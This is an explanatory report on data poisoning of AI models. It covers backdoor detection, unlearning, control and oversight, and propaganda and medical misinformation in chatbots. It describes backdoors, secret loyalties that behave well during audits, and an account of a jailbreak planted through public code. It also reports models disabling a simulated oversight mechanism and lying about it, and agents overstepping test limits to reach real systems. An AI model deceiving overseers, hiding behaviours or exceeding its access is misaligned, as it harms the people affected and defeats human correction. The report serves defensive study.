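Human investigations are slow, so Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do the work. They made 56 versions of an open model with 70 billion weights. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and most were trained not to reveal it. The agent could question a model at length and then submit ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the most useful extra tool, which had another model write many varied openings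 for the investigated model to continue.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. The best tool reached 86.6% on one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but gave much smaller gains on models trained on examples of it. Tools that examine a model's internals did worse overall than the best conversational ones. Some tools found useful evidence that the agent then failed to use or to distinguish from noise.

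These figures are lenient because the agent had ten guesses, and they don't include a rate of false accusations because every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior. The agent also ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better. Lamerton and Roger found that auditors who could only converse with a model detected no secret loyalties unless they already knew whom the model served.

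Screening the training data flagged some of the poison, which suggests that an auditor should ask for the data as well as the model. Commercial developers rarely give outsiders either, so an independent audit usually starts with the weakest kind of access.

### Further training and unlearning

A developer that finds a backdoor can try to remove it with more training. Training on clean data sometimes removes most of the backdoor and sometimes barely weakens it. If the developer knows the trigger, it can train the model on prompts that contain the trigger and check the result. If it doesn't, training against bad behaviour can backfire. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that when Hubinger and colleagues trained their sleeper agents on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the backdoor became harder to detect.

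Unlearning is a more direct approach. It aims to remove the influence of particular training examples, ideally leaving the same model that the developer would have got by training from scratch without them (*Delta-Influence*, 2024). Researchers developed it largely for privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their data and the company knows which data to remove.

Machine unlearning has worked poorly against poison. Pawelczyk et al. (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, conclude that current methods are "not yet ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on image classifiers and found that success varied greatly with the type of attack, even though the tests assumed that the developer had already identified all the poisoned data.

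A developer will usually have found only some of the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that knowing 80% of the manipulated data was not enough to fix the model, even when the manipulation affected just 1% of the training set. Retraining from scratch without the known 80% also failed, because the new model learned the same thing from the remaining 20%.

One unlearning method removed a simple image backdoor when the researchers knew only 10% of the manipulated data, a case in which retraining failed. The method weakens the weights that matter most to the known examples, and the other poisoned examples presumably relied on the same weights. Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed the method further in *Potion* and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Large language models are a much harder case, and it is unclear whether the weights behind a backdoor in them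 are as easy to separate from the rest.

### Retraining and withdrawal

Retraining from scratch is the most expensive remedy, and the surest if the developer knows all of the poisoned data. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they may be able to restart from one that predates the poison. This works well if the poison came in during post-training, because the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only post-training, which is cheaper.

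Restarting training from an earlier saved copy of the model works less well if the poison is scattered through the pretraining data. A copy saved halfway through pretraining would already have trained on about half of the poison. For Olmo 3, restarting from the halfway point would also take another three weeks or more on up to 1,024 chips.

The share of poisoned documents a developer has to find depends on how many there were. If Souly and colleagues' result holds more widely, finding 80% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 50, probably too few to plant the same backdoor again, while finding 80% of 2,500 would leave 500, which is more than enough. The developer can't tell which case it is in because it doesn't know how many documents it has missed.

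Withdrawing the model requires no understanding of the backdoor. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that Microsoft's scanner detects backdoors but doesn't remove them, and that the main option for a flagged model is to discard it. A company that downloaded the model for free can easily discard it if it has an alternative, but the developer that trained it would lose its product. Going back to an earlier model helps only if that model wasn't trained on the same poisoned data, and successive models from one developer often share much of their data.

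### Permissions and human confirmation as a backstop

A developer that can't be sure a model is clean can limit what the model is able to do. Banerjee and Aarne include this under "AI control", which focuses on detecting and blocking harmful behaviour while a system is in use, because nobody may ever be certain of the system's integrity.

Suppose Maria's assistant can prepare payments, but her bank requires her to approve any payment to a new account. The rule protects her whether the assistant has a backdoor, followed an instruction in a stranger's email or made a mistake. Because nobody has to find the cause first, limiting permissions is the only defence here that doesn't get weaker when the poison is harder to detect.

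The rule works because payments to new accounts are easy for Maria to check and rare enough that she won't tire of checking them. Confirmation therefore protects best against actions that are unusual, serious and easy for a person to judge, such as deleting a customer database. It does little against a subtle flaw in a thousand lines of code that the assistant wrote, because Maria would approve the code without seeing the flaw.

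Permissions also don't limit what a system tells people. A chatbot can give slightly biased advice about pensions without having access to anything. Automatic monitoring can help, but the monitor is often another language model, which might have the same fault if it learned from the same data.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that names data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components. Article 10 sets data quality requirements and requires developers to consider where their data comes from.

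Neither article applies yet. The duties on many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For high-risk AI built into products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. That concern is reasonable for Article 15, which doesn't specify how good a defence against poisoning has to be.

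An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, but its developer has duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, which have applied since August 2025. It must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training content, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. These duties don't mention data poisoning by name, but a developer could hardly assess serious risks properly without considering it. The summary gives outsiders some idea of where poison could get in, but not enough detail to look for it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also give the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

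Official guidance on data security covers more of the practical steps, but it isn't binding. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from several countries published advice on protecting the data that AI systems learn from. They recommend tracking provenance, checking that files have not changed and using digital signatures. These steps help against tampering with known datasets, but much less against a new web page that was malicious from the start. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the market alone won't produce adequate defences and call on NIST to write more concrete, voluntary standards for the whole life of an AI system.

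### Whether poisoning favours the defender

Anthropic makes a good argument that poisoning favours defenders because attackers have to move first. A developer can examine the same data and model again whenever better tools appear. For example, a company that kept a model from 2024 can run Microsoft's 2026 scanner on it, and anyone who poisoned it could not have known what that scanner would look for.

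The detection research supports this more strongly than the early work on sleeper agents suggested it would. Backdoors in real models appear to respond to triggers the attacker didn't intend, leave poisoned examples in the model's memory and disturb its activations on related subjects. A defender needs to find only one of these traces. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors without detectable traces are possible in principle, but their proof assumes that the attacker controls the training process.

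However, acting after the attacker helps a defender only if the defender knows there has been an attack. The attacker chooses one behaviour and one trigger, while the developer has to consider every possible behaviour and trigger, usually without any sign that something is wrong. The best detection rates also come from tests on backdoors that researchers added in post-training to models with at most 14 billion weights. No developer has published a comparable rate for poison that entered a commercial model through web data.

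Attackers may already have had some success. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator used text in public code repositories to plant a way past the restrictions of DeepSeek R1, a leading open model. Their source is an account the researcher co-wrote, and the case is known because he publicised it. Someone with worse intentions would have kept quiet, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence of how many there have been.

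The defender's advantage is also uneven. A large laboratory has the training data, the weights, saved copies of the model and the staff to investigate them. A company that adapts a downloaded model can scan the weights, but it can't search the original data or retrain the model without the poisoned part. A business like Maria's, which pays for an assistant through an online service, has none of these things and depends on the developer to have checked for poison.

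## What it means for the programmer to lose control

Developers control a behaviour when they can predict when it will occur, notice when it does, stop the system until the model is fixed, and correct the model so that the behaviour no longer occurs. Control in this sense always concerns a particular behaviour. The developer of the bird app might fully control how it labels robins but have no control over what it does when a photograph contains a yellow sticker.

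These abilities can fail separately. OpenAI didn't predict its models' goblin habit, but it noticed the habit, traced the cause and removed it. Developers can predict prompt injection failures well enough to publish attack success rates, but nobody has found a way to correct the underlying weakness. A developer that has released a model's weights may understand a fault and have fixed it in the next version, but it can't stop other people from running the old one.

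Failing to notice a problem does the most damage, because the programmer then has no reason to use the other abilities. A company that hosts its own model could withdraw it within hours, but it won't if nothing looks wrong.

### Who has control instead

When poisoning takes a behaviour out of the developer's control, either the attacker gains control of it, nobody controls it, or the system itself acts against human control.

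A backdoor that works as planned gives the attacker some of the control the developer lost. The attacker knows the trigger, so they can predict the behaviour and set it off. But this control is limited. An attacker who planted a command in a coding agent through its training data can't fix a mistake in the command afterwards or prevent someone else from discovering and using the trigger.

The programmer can lose control without anyone else gaining it, either because the poison doesn't work as intended or because the attacker never wanted to steer the model. The members of Poison Fountain want models to get worse but don't choose the particular errors. Emergent misalignment could have a similar result, since the attacker can't choose which harmful behaviour will appear. Twitter users could make Tay repeat a sentence, but none of them decided what it would post to the next person.

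In the remaining case, the system's own actions undermine people's attempts to monitor, correct or shut it down. The system doesn't have to be conscious to do this, since Bengio and colleagues define the relevant abilities purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects. They describe a laboratory experiment in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Poisoning could cause such behaviour as an unplanned side effect or because an attacker intended it. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone might design a system to undermine control, out of malice or because they think less human control would be good. They don't know how common such motives are or whether people with these motives could direct future systems to do this.

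Bengio and colleagues define "loss of control" as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is much larger than a developer's loss of control over one behaviour. A model with millions of users that an attacker secretly controlled would not meet the definition, because the attacker would still control it. Neither would a model left with a strange behaviour by a misfired attack, as long as the developer could switch it off. A system that acted against human control would come closest, but only if people could not easily regain control of it.

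Experts disagree widely about the risk of losing control of AI in the larger sense. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others dismiss such outcomes. Even if the sceptics are right, poisoning could make a developer lose control of what its coding agent does in one situation, so doubts about the larger risk are little reassurance about poisoning.

According to Bengio and colleagues, a system could escape control only if it had the necessary capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Poisoning mainly affects propensity. It could give a harmful tendency to a model that was already capable and already had access to, say, a power station, but it doesn't provide the capability or the access. Much of the debate about loss of control concerns whether such a tendency would arise by accident, but an attacker could create one deliberately.

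### The argument and its weak points

The case that a developer can lose control without knowing it has four premises:

1. The developer trains on data it has not vetted.
2. A hostile party can place data there that changes the model's behaviour.
3. Tests may not reveal the change.
4. Later training may not remove it.

If all four are true, the developer may lack control over a behaviour while believing it has it.

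Developers could reasonably dispute the first premise, since they discard most of the web pages they collect, and vetting data doesn't require a person to read every page. Checking a sample works well when a fault usually affects a whole batch, but it would probably miss 250 poisoned documents scattered among billions of good ones. Developers' filters also measure a page's quality and don't establish why somebody wrote it.

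A better objection is that an assistant's behaviour depends much more on post-training than on web text, and developers choose post-training data carefully. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less rigorously than web data, because everyone knows that strangers can write on the web, while companies may underestimate the threat from their own staff. This is their judgement, and they did not measure it. It would be fairer to say that developers vet nearly all their data for quality but much less of it for hostile intent, so careful selection does not rule out poisoning.

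The second premise is more doubtful, at least when the attacker is an outsider. Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning through public data a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't control whether the data survives filtering, whether the developer selects it, or whether it affects the model as intended. Most experiments avoid the first two problems by putting the poison straight into the training set. It would therefore be hard for an outsider to plant a chosen behaviour in a chosen commercial model. It is more plausible that someone could plant some behaviour in some model, since posting text is easy and an attacker can keep trying. The backdoor that Pliny the Liberator reported planting in DeepSeek R1 seems to be an example.

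An attack that fails to achieve the attacker's goal can still deprive the developer of control, because the poisoned data can make the model behave in a way that neither of them chose.

A developer can reply to the third premise that testing isn't its only chance to find a problem. A backdoor has to become active to do harm, and a company that records what its models do can search those records. Anthropic has done such a search on a very large scale, although it was looking for something other than poisoning. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet.

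Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

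This is good evidence that records help, and records this complete help a developer a lot. But Anthropic had the record of a break-in for about seven months before anybody noticed it, even though a break-in is conspicuous. Internet access also leaves traces that software can search for, such as web addresses. A poisoned coding agent that wrote one subtly flawed line in a thousand would leave a record too, but the developer wouldn't know what to search for.

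Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks.

A developer that overestimates its tests will also overestimate its control. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in March. Its main disagreement with the company was over how sensitive the alignment tests were, given that models may recognise when somebody is testing them. To see why sensitivity matters, let $q$ be the probability, before testing, that a model has a backdoor, and $d$ the probability that the tests would reveal one. If the model passes, the probability that it has a backdoor is

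$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $q$ is 1%. A developer who believes that its tests catch 95% of backdoors will conclude from a pass that the probability of a backdoor has fallen to 0.05%, or about one in 2,000. But if the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and the tests consist of 100,000 random prompts, they have only about a 9.5% chance of including it. A pass then lowers the probability only to 0.91%, or about one in 110. The developer has read the test result correctly but underestimates the probability of a backdoor by a factor of about 18.

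The fourth premise, that clean training may not remove a backdoor, is true, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim people often make, that it usually won't. Clean training almost wiped out the backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, though not the one in Hu and colleagues' agents. Commercial developers do far more clean training than most researchers, but they can't aim it at a behaviour they don't know about.

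The premises are about what can happen, so the conclusion is too. The evidence for the premises comes from separate experiments, and nobody has publicly shown every step in a single experiment on a commercial model. Pliny's backdoor comes closest, but the evidence for it is an account he co-wrote.

The first three premises of the argument that AI developers lack control also largely hold for nearly everyone who writes software. Programmers rely on code that strangers wrote and that they have never read, and attackers have hidden backdoors in such code. Some programmers will therefore object that the argument would show they lack control too. But a programmer can delete malicious lines and check that they are gone, whereas an AI developer who has found a backdoor may still be unable to correct it, or to tell whether a correction worked.

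### Three hard cases

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor and then forgets the trigger. The weights stay the same, but the attacker can no longer predict the behaviour or set it off deliberately. The developer hasn't gained control of it either, because a user who happened to write the trigger would still set off the backdoor. Control is therefore a relation between people and a behaviour, and an inspector couldn't determine who has it from the weights alone.

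If the forgotten trigger is a long random string, probably nobody will ever write it. The developer still seems to lack control over the behaviour it would trigger, even if that behaviour never occurs, so a lack of control isn't always dangerous. But the developer can't be sure the behaviour will never occur, because many backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their trigger.

Suppose a developer finds a backdoor in a model that it released for download. The developer publishes a warning, withdraws the model and fixes the next version. It can predict what the old model will do, but it can't see what happens on other people's computers or stop them from running their copies. Each of those people can stop only their own copy. It is therefore better to ask who controls which copy than whether the model is under control. Bengio and colleagues' definition doesn't clearly cover this case,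 because every copy has an operator, so none is outside anyone's control, but recovering all of them could be practically impossible. The developer gave up its ability to stop the model when it released the weights, though this became a problem only because of the backdoor.

The hardest case is a poisoned agent whose permissions block every harmful act. For example, Maria's assistant might have a backdoor that makes it try to pay a criminal, but her bank rejects every such payment. The developer can't predict or correct the behaviour. Under the definition used here, the developer has lost control of what the agent attempts, even though Maria and her bank still control the outcome.

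For Maria, the second kind of control matters more. The rejected payments could also restore some of the first kind, because a payment nobody requested is evidence of a fault that the developer can investigate if somebody reports it. But the example assumes that somebody listed every harmful act in advance and that the permissions don't change. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may face pressure to cut back on safeguards such as limited permissions when these are costly or slow to develop. If Maria got tired of rejected payments and loosened the rule, the backdoor would still be there.

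### Secret loyalties

All three cases involve a fixed backdoor. A secret loyalty, a model's hidden disposition to advance one party's interests, can be much more flexible. In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne described a sophisticated form in which a model schemes for an attacker across many different situations without needing a trigger. They consider it the most severe long-term threat to the integrity of AI systems.

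Suppose a town council uses an AI system to help choose contractors, and the attacker owns a paving company. With a fixed backdoor, the system might recommend the company whenever a document contains a certain phrase. With a secret loyalty, it could act in the company's interest even in situations the attacker hadn't foreseen. It might word a call for bids to suit the company, leave a rival's good reference out of a summary a month later, and give fair answers whenever the questions looked like an audit.

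Banerjee and Aarne contrast this with a general political bias, such as a tendency to favour the Chinese Communist Party. They think testers can find such a bias fairly easily by asking a model many questions on sensitive topics, because the bias doesn't depend on a trigger. A sophisticated secret loyalty doesn't depend on one either, but a model with such a loyalty would adapt its behaviour to avoid detection.

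A developer can look for the trigger of a fixed backdoor and retrain the model against it. A secret loyalty might have no trigger to find, and good behaviour after retraining could mean either that the loyalty was gone or that the model was hiding it. All four parts of control could then fail at the same time.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that poison which creates a simple bias in a current model could create sophisticated scheming in a more capable one. In their view, the main difference between the two is the model's capabilities, and the attacker's method may be exactly the same. They cite no experiment that shows this happening. But if they are right, a developer can't assume that an old dataset is safe because earlier models trained on it behaved well.

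They also doubt that an outsider could create a sophisticated loyalty by poisoning pretraining data. Such a loyalty may require precise changes to a model's behaviour, and text scattered across the web is an indirect way to make them. This doubt seems well founded, since even the simple backdoors in Hu and colleagues' experiment varied widely between training runs.

An insider who can alter post-training data has a better chance, because they can study the filters and write data that gets past them. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and give a plausible business reason for unusual access. They also consider whether a misaligned model could tamper with its successor's training. AI companies already use their models to write code and want them to automate research, so a model could have many opportunities to do this.

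Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but might acquire them soon. Lamerton and Roger's experiment showed that narrower loyalties are already possible, but sophisticated loyalties that involve such scheming are still only a prediction.

### Newer evidence on control

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", using "loss of control" in their own, broader sense. Their main reasons were that systems had shown the relevant behaviour only in rudimentary forms in laboratories, and that agents still lost track of their progress on longer tasks. Evidence published since has weakened this assessment but not overturned it.

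Some of that evidence comes from security tests. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its generally released models were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

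Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts this among three major incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes and took unauthorised actions. In another, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. Some edits appeared under a name that looked the same as an administrator's because a Cyrillic letter had replaced the matching Latin one. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person, which he thinks hides more important issues.

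None of these incidents is known to involve poisoned data, and none meets Bengio and colleagues' definition, because people regained control without extreme effort or loss. But they show that agents can now overstep their limits outside a simulation. A model that can do this by accident could probably also be poisoned to do it.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, as their best guess, the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"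 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and they didn't change their conclusions. They found that Anthropic's evidence was too weak to establish that it had control, but they did not find that it had lost control of a model. The argument about poisoning predicts that a developer will be in this position if its tests are less sensitive than it thinks.

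Reassurance based on models' limited capabilities may not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether the same models could speed up AI research, this time with extensive access to private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

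Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. This is the part of the report most relevant to poisoning, and it takes up no more than one of the 186 pages. The company argues that inserting a capable backdoor without detection would be difficult, and that few people would have a motive to engineer a catastrophe.

The first part of this argument relies on monitoring that Jurkovic and colleagues considered weaker than it looked. The second part conflicts with Banerjee and Aarne's view that states have strong incentives to compromise AI systems and are the most likely attackers. The conflict is partly about what counts as a successful attack. A state might want a rival's coding agents to write slightly weaker software for years, which would be a serious loss of control for the developer even if it never led to a catastrophe.

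## How a poisoned system could harm the public

A poisoned system could give people false information, write unsafe software, help criminals or take harmful actions itself. The evidence for these harms is uneven. Chatbots in public use already repeat false stories from propaganda websites, though probably not because anyone poisoned their training. In experiments, poisoned models have given harmful medical answers and written insecure code. The most serious possibilities, such as an attack on a country's infrastructure, are supported only by arguments.

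### False stories from the Pravda network

The Pravda network, which has about 150 websites, published roughly 3.6 million pro-Russian articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false stories from the network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots identified the stories as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%.

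Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network was writing for AI models rather than human readers. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that pushing their narratives could "change worldwide AI". His claim suggests that somebody intended to influence models, but it is weak evidence that they succeeded, because propagandists have good reasons to exaggerate their influence.

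*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, disputes NewsGuard's conclusion. In April 2025 the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites only when answering narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and never when answering questions about widely debunked falsehoods.

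The researchers attribute these results to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds whatever exists, even if it is propaganda. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and not publishing all of them. This is a fair objection to treating 33% as the rate that ordinary users would see. The researchers' own 5% figure also depends on the questions they chose, and 13 questions asked on one day are too few to establish that rate.

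Data voids and deliberate manipulation can both be part of the explanation. Reliable newspapers don't usually report that an event didn't happen, so anyone who invents an event also creates a data void. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the disinformation research organisation GDI, gives the example of a false claim that Russia had captured the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. When the model Mistral Large was asked eight times whether this had happened, some of its answers were "yes" and others were that there was no evidence.

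GDI chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Two other audits in 2026 used broader sets of questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint experiment with NewsGuard, tested six chatbots on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) covers a much larger set of nearly 90,000 answers from five models. The researchers' software generated the questions from Russian propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

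| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False stories from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the story |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 questions, some on well-known falsehoods and some on details found only in Pravda stories | 5% supported a false claim |
| GDI | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated a contested or false claim, often with a warning |
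| NPR | 30 questions about 15 false stories | About 25% failed to debunk the story clearly |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions about Ukraine | Under 10% agreed with a propaganda narrative |

The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference between these results. GDI's figure covers the subjects where chatbots are weakest, and it includes answers that warned the reader. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral Large presented it as true in 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%. Greene and Shapiro's study is the best guide to ordinary use, and they found agreement with propaganda was even rarer for questions that didn't come from propaganda themes. None of the audits measured whether anybody believed the answers.

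The harm also depends on what people would have used instead. NPR found that chatbots challenged false stories more often than the first page of ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above those results challenged them less often.

### Training or live search

The Pravda results more likely came from live search than from training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found that the Common Crawl web archive held only 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024. NewsGuard published its audit four months later, so the models it tested could hardly have learned the stories from that archive. They could have learned some from pages collected by developers' own crawlers, but many of the chatbots' answers in these audits linked to the propaganda pages, as expected if they had used search. Some of the stories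 in NPR's test first appeared in the same month as the test, too late to be included in most training data.

A study of Latvia's 2026 election also suggests that search can bring hostile sources into AI answers. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the election, so the paper mainly attributes these citations to the way assistants select sources rather than to a coordinated campaign. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations, and most of the rest came from openly Russian state media and institutions. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids can't be the whole explanation. The answers were generally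 factual, but they rarely told voters that a source belonged to a state.

When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's search results, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the claims did not clearly change. The model might have learned the claims in training or found them on sites that weren't on the list, but 34 pairs of answers are too few to tell.

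Training could matter more for future models. By November 2025, Common Crawl held roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda pages. DFRLab's conclusion that these pages will almost certainly skew models' answers goes beyond its evidence, because developers may filter them out, as DFRLab acknowledges. DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but a false story about the war in Ukraine, unlike a rare trigger, has to compete with a great deal of accurate reporting.

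DFRLab couldn't test whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had learned from the Pravda pages, because the model's knowledge cutoff was December 2023. The model did reproduce the rest of an older article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word when given the first sentence. But DFRLab couldn't get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. So some propaganda does get into a model's weights, but being in the archive doesn't guarantee it. A model that can complete an article won't necessarily present the article to users as true.

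There is stronger evidence that training on state media changes the opinions a model expresses. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in a public training dataset, or 1.64% of the total, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They then trained an open model with 13 billion weights further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese.

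Waight and colleagues also looked for signs of this influence in commercial models. They asked the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and English, and human judges who didn't know which was which found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models gave more favourable answers about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Other differences between languages could contribute to this correlation, but together with the training experiment, it is good evidence that governments already influence commercial models through the media they control.

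Most of this influence isn't data poisoning, because governments wrote the material for their own citizens. But it shows that a government with enough control over what people publish in a language can shift a model's answers without a trigger or hidden text. Waight and colleagues point out that governments now have more reason to do this deliberately.

### Real cases of poisoned models

To confirm that somebody has poisoned a widely used model, an investigator would need to show that the person meant to change the model, that the model trained on their data, and that this training caused the behaviour. In the Pravda case, there is some evidence of intent but little evidence of training. There is good evidence that the RT article was used in training, but none that its writer had AI models in mind.

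The strongest public claim that someone poisoned a leading language model is that Pliny the Liberator planted a way past DeepSeek R1's restrictions. He says he did it, so the intent isn't in doubt. Banerjee and Aarne treat it as a successful attack, but they rely on his account and mention no confirmation from DeepSeek or independent test.

What Pliny saw has other possible explanations. The system could have found his text through live search. The model's restrictions could also have been so weak that many other texts would have had the same effect, whether or not the model had trained on his. An outsider could check the first explanation by running the model without web access. They could check the second by trying comparable texts the model had never encountered, and by testing a version trained before Pliny published his.

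The developer could go much further by searching the training data for the text and training a smaller model with and without it. If DeepSeek reported that it had done this and found an effect, that would count as confirmation. Without such a report, the case is plausible but unconfirmed. Deciding whether to take poisoning seriously doesn't require this proof, but it would be wrong to cite the case as proof that outsiders can reliably poison leading models.

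The case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay is better documented, because the company itself blamed a coordinated attack, but it is unclear how much Tay learned from its users. No developer of a widely used language model appears to have confirmed that an outsider planted a backdoor in the model through its training data. Such attacks may be rare, unsuccessful or undetected, and developers have commercial reasons not to disclose any they find.

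### Medical errors that tests miss

The best experimental evidence of a direct danger to the public comes from medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models. TechSpot reports that they chose 20 topics from each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its documents.

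In one study, researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to make harmful medical errors. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, put the increase at 4.8% on prompts designed to bring out harmful answers. The poisoned models still scored as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical language models, so a hospital that compared products by these scores would have had no reason to prefer a clean model.

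A rise of 4.8% is modest, and no patients took part in the experiment. The researchers put the misinformation straight into the dataset, so they did not test whether it would get past a developer's filters. Artsi and colleagues report that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from web sources without moderators, which suggests that an attacker could find places to post misinformation.

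Alber and colleagues propose a safeguard that checks the model's output, so nobody has to find the poisoned training data. It uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. If a model wrote that an antibiotic cures a viral infection, the software would flag the statement because that relationship isn't in the graph. In their test, it caught 91.9% of harmful content, and about four in five of the passages it flagged were harmful.

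This method works equally well on poison and on ordinary mistakes, but it would miss about one harmful passage in 12. If harmful statements are rarer in a real hospital than in the test, a larger share of the warnings will be false, and busy staff may start to ignore them. A graph also can't easily catch a dangerous omission, such as an answer that correctly recommends a drug but leaves out the warning for pregnant women.

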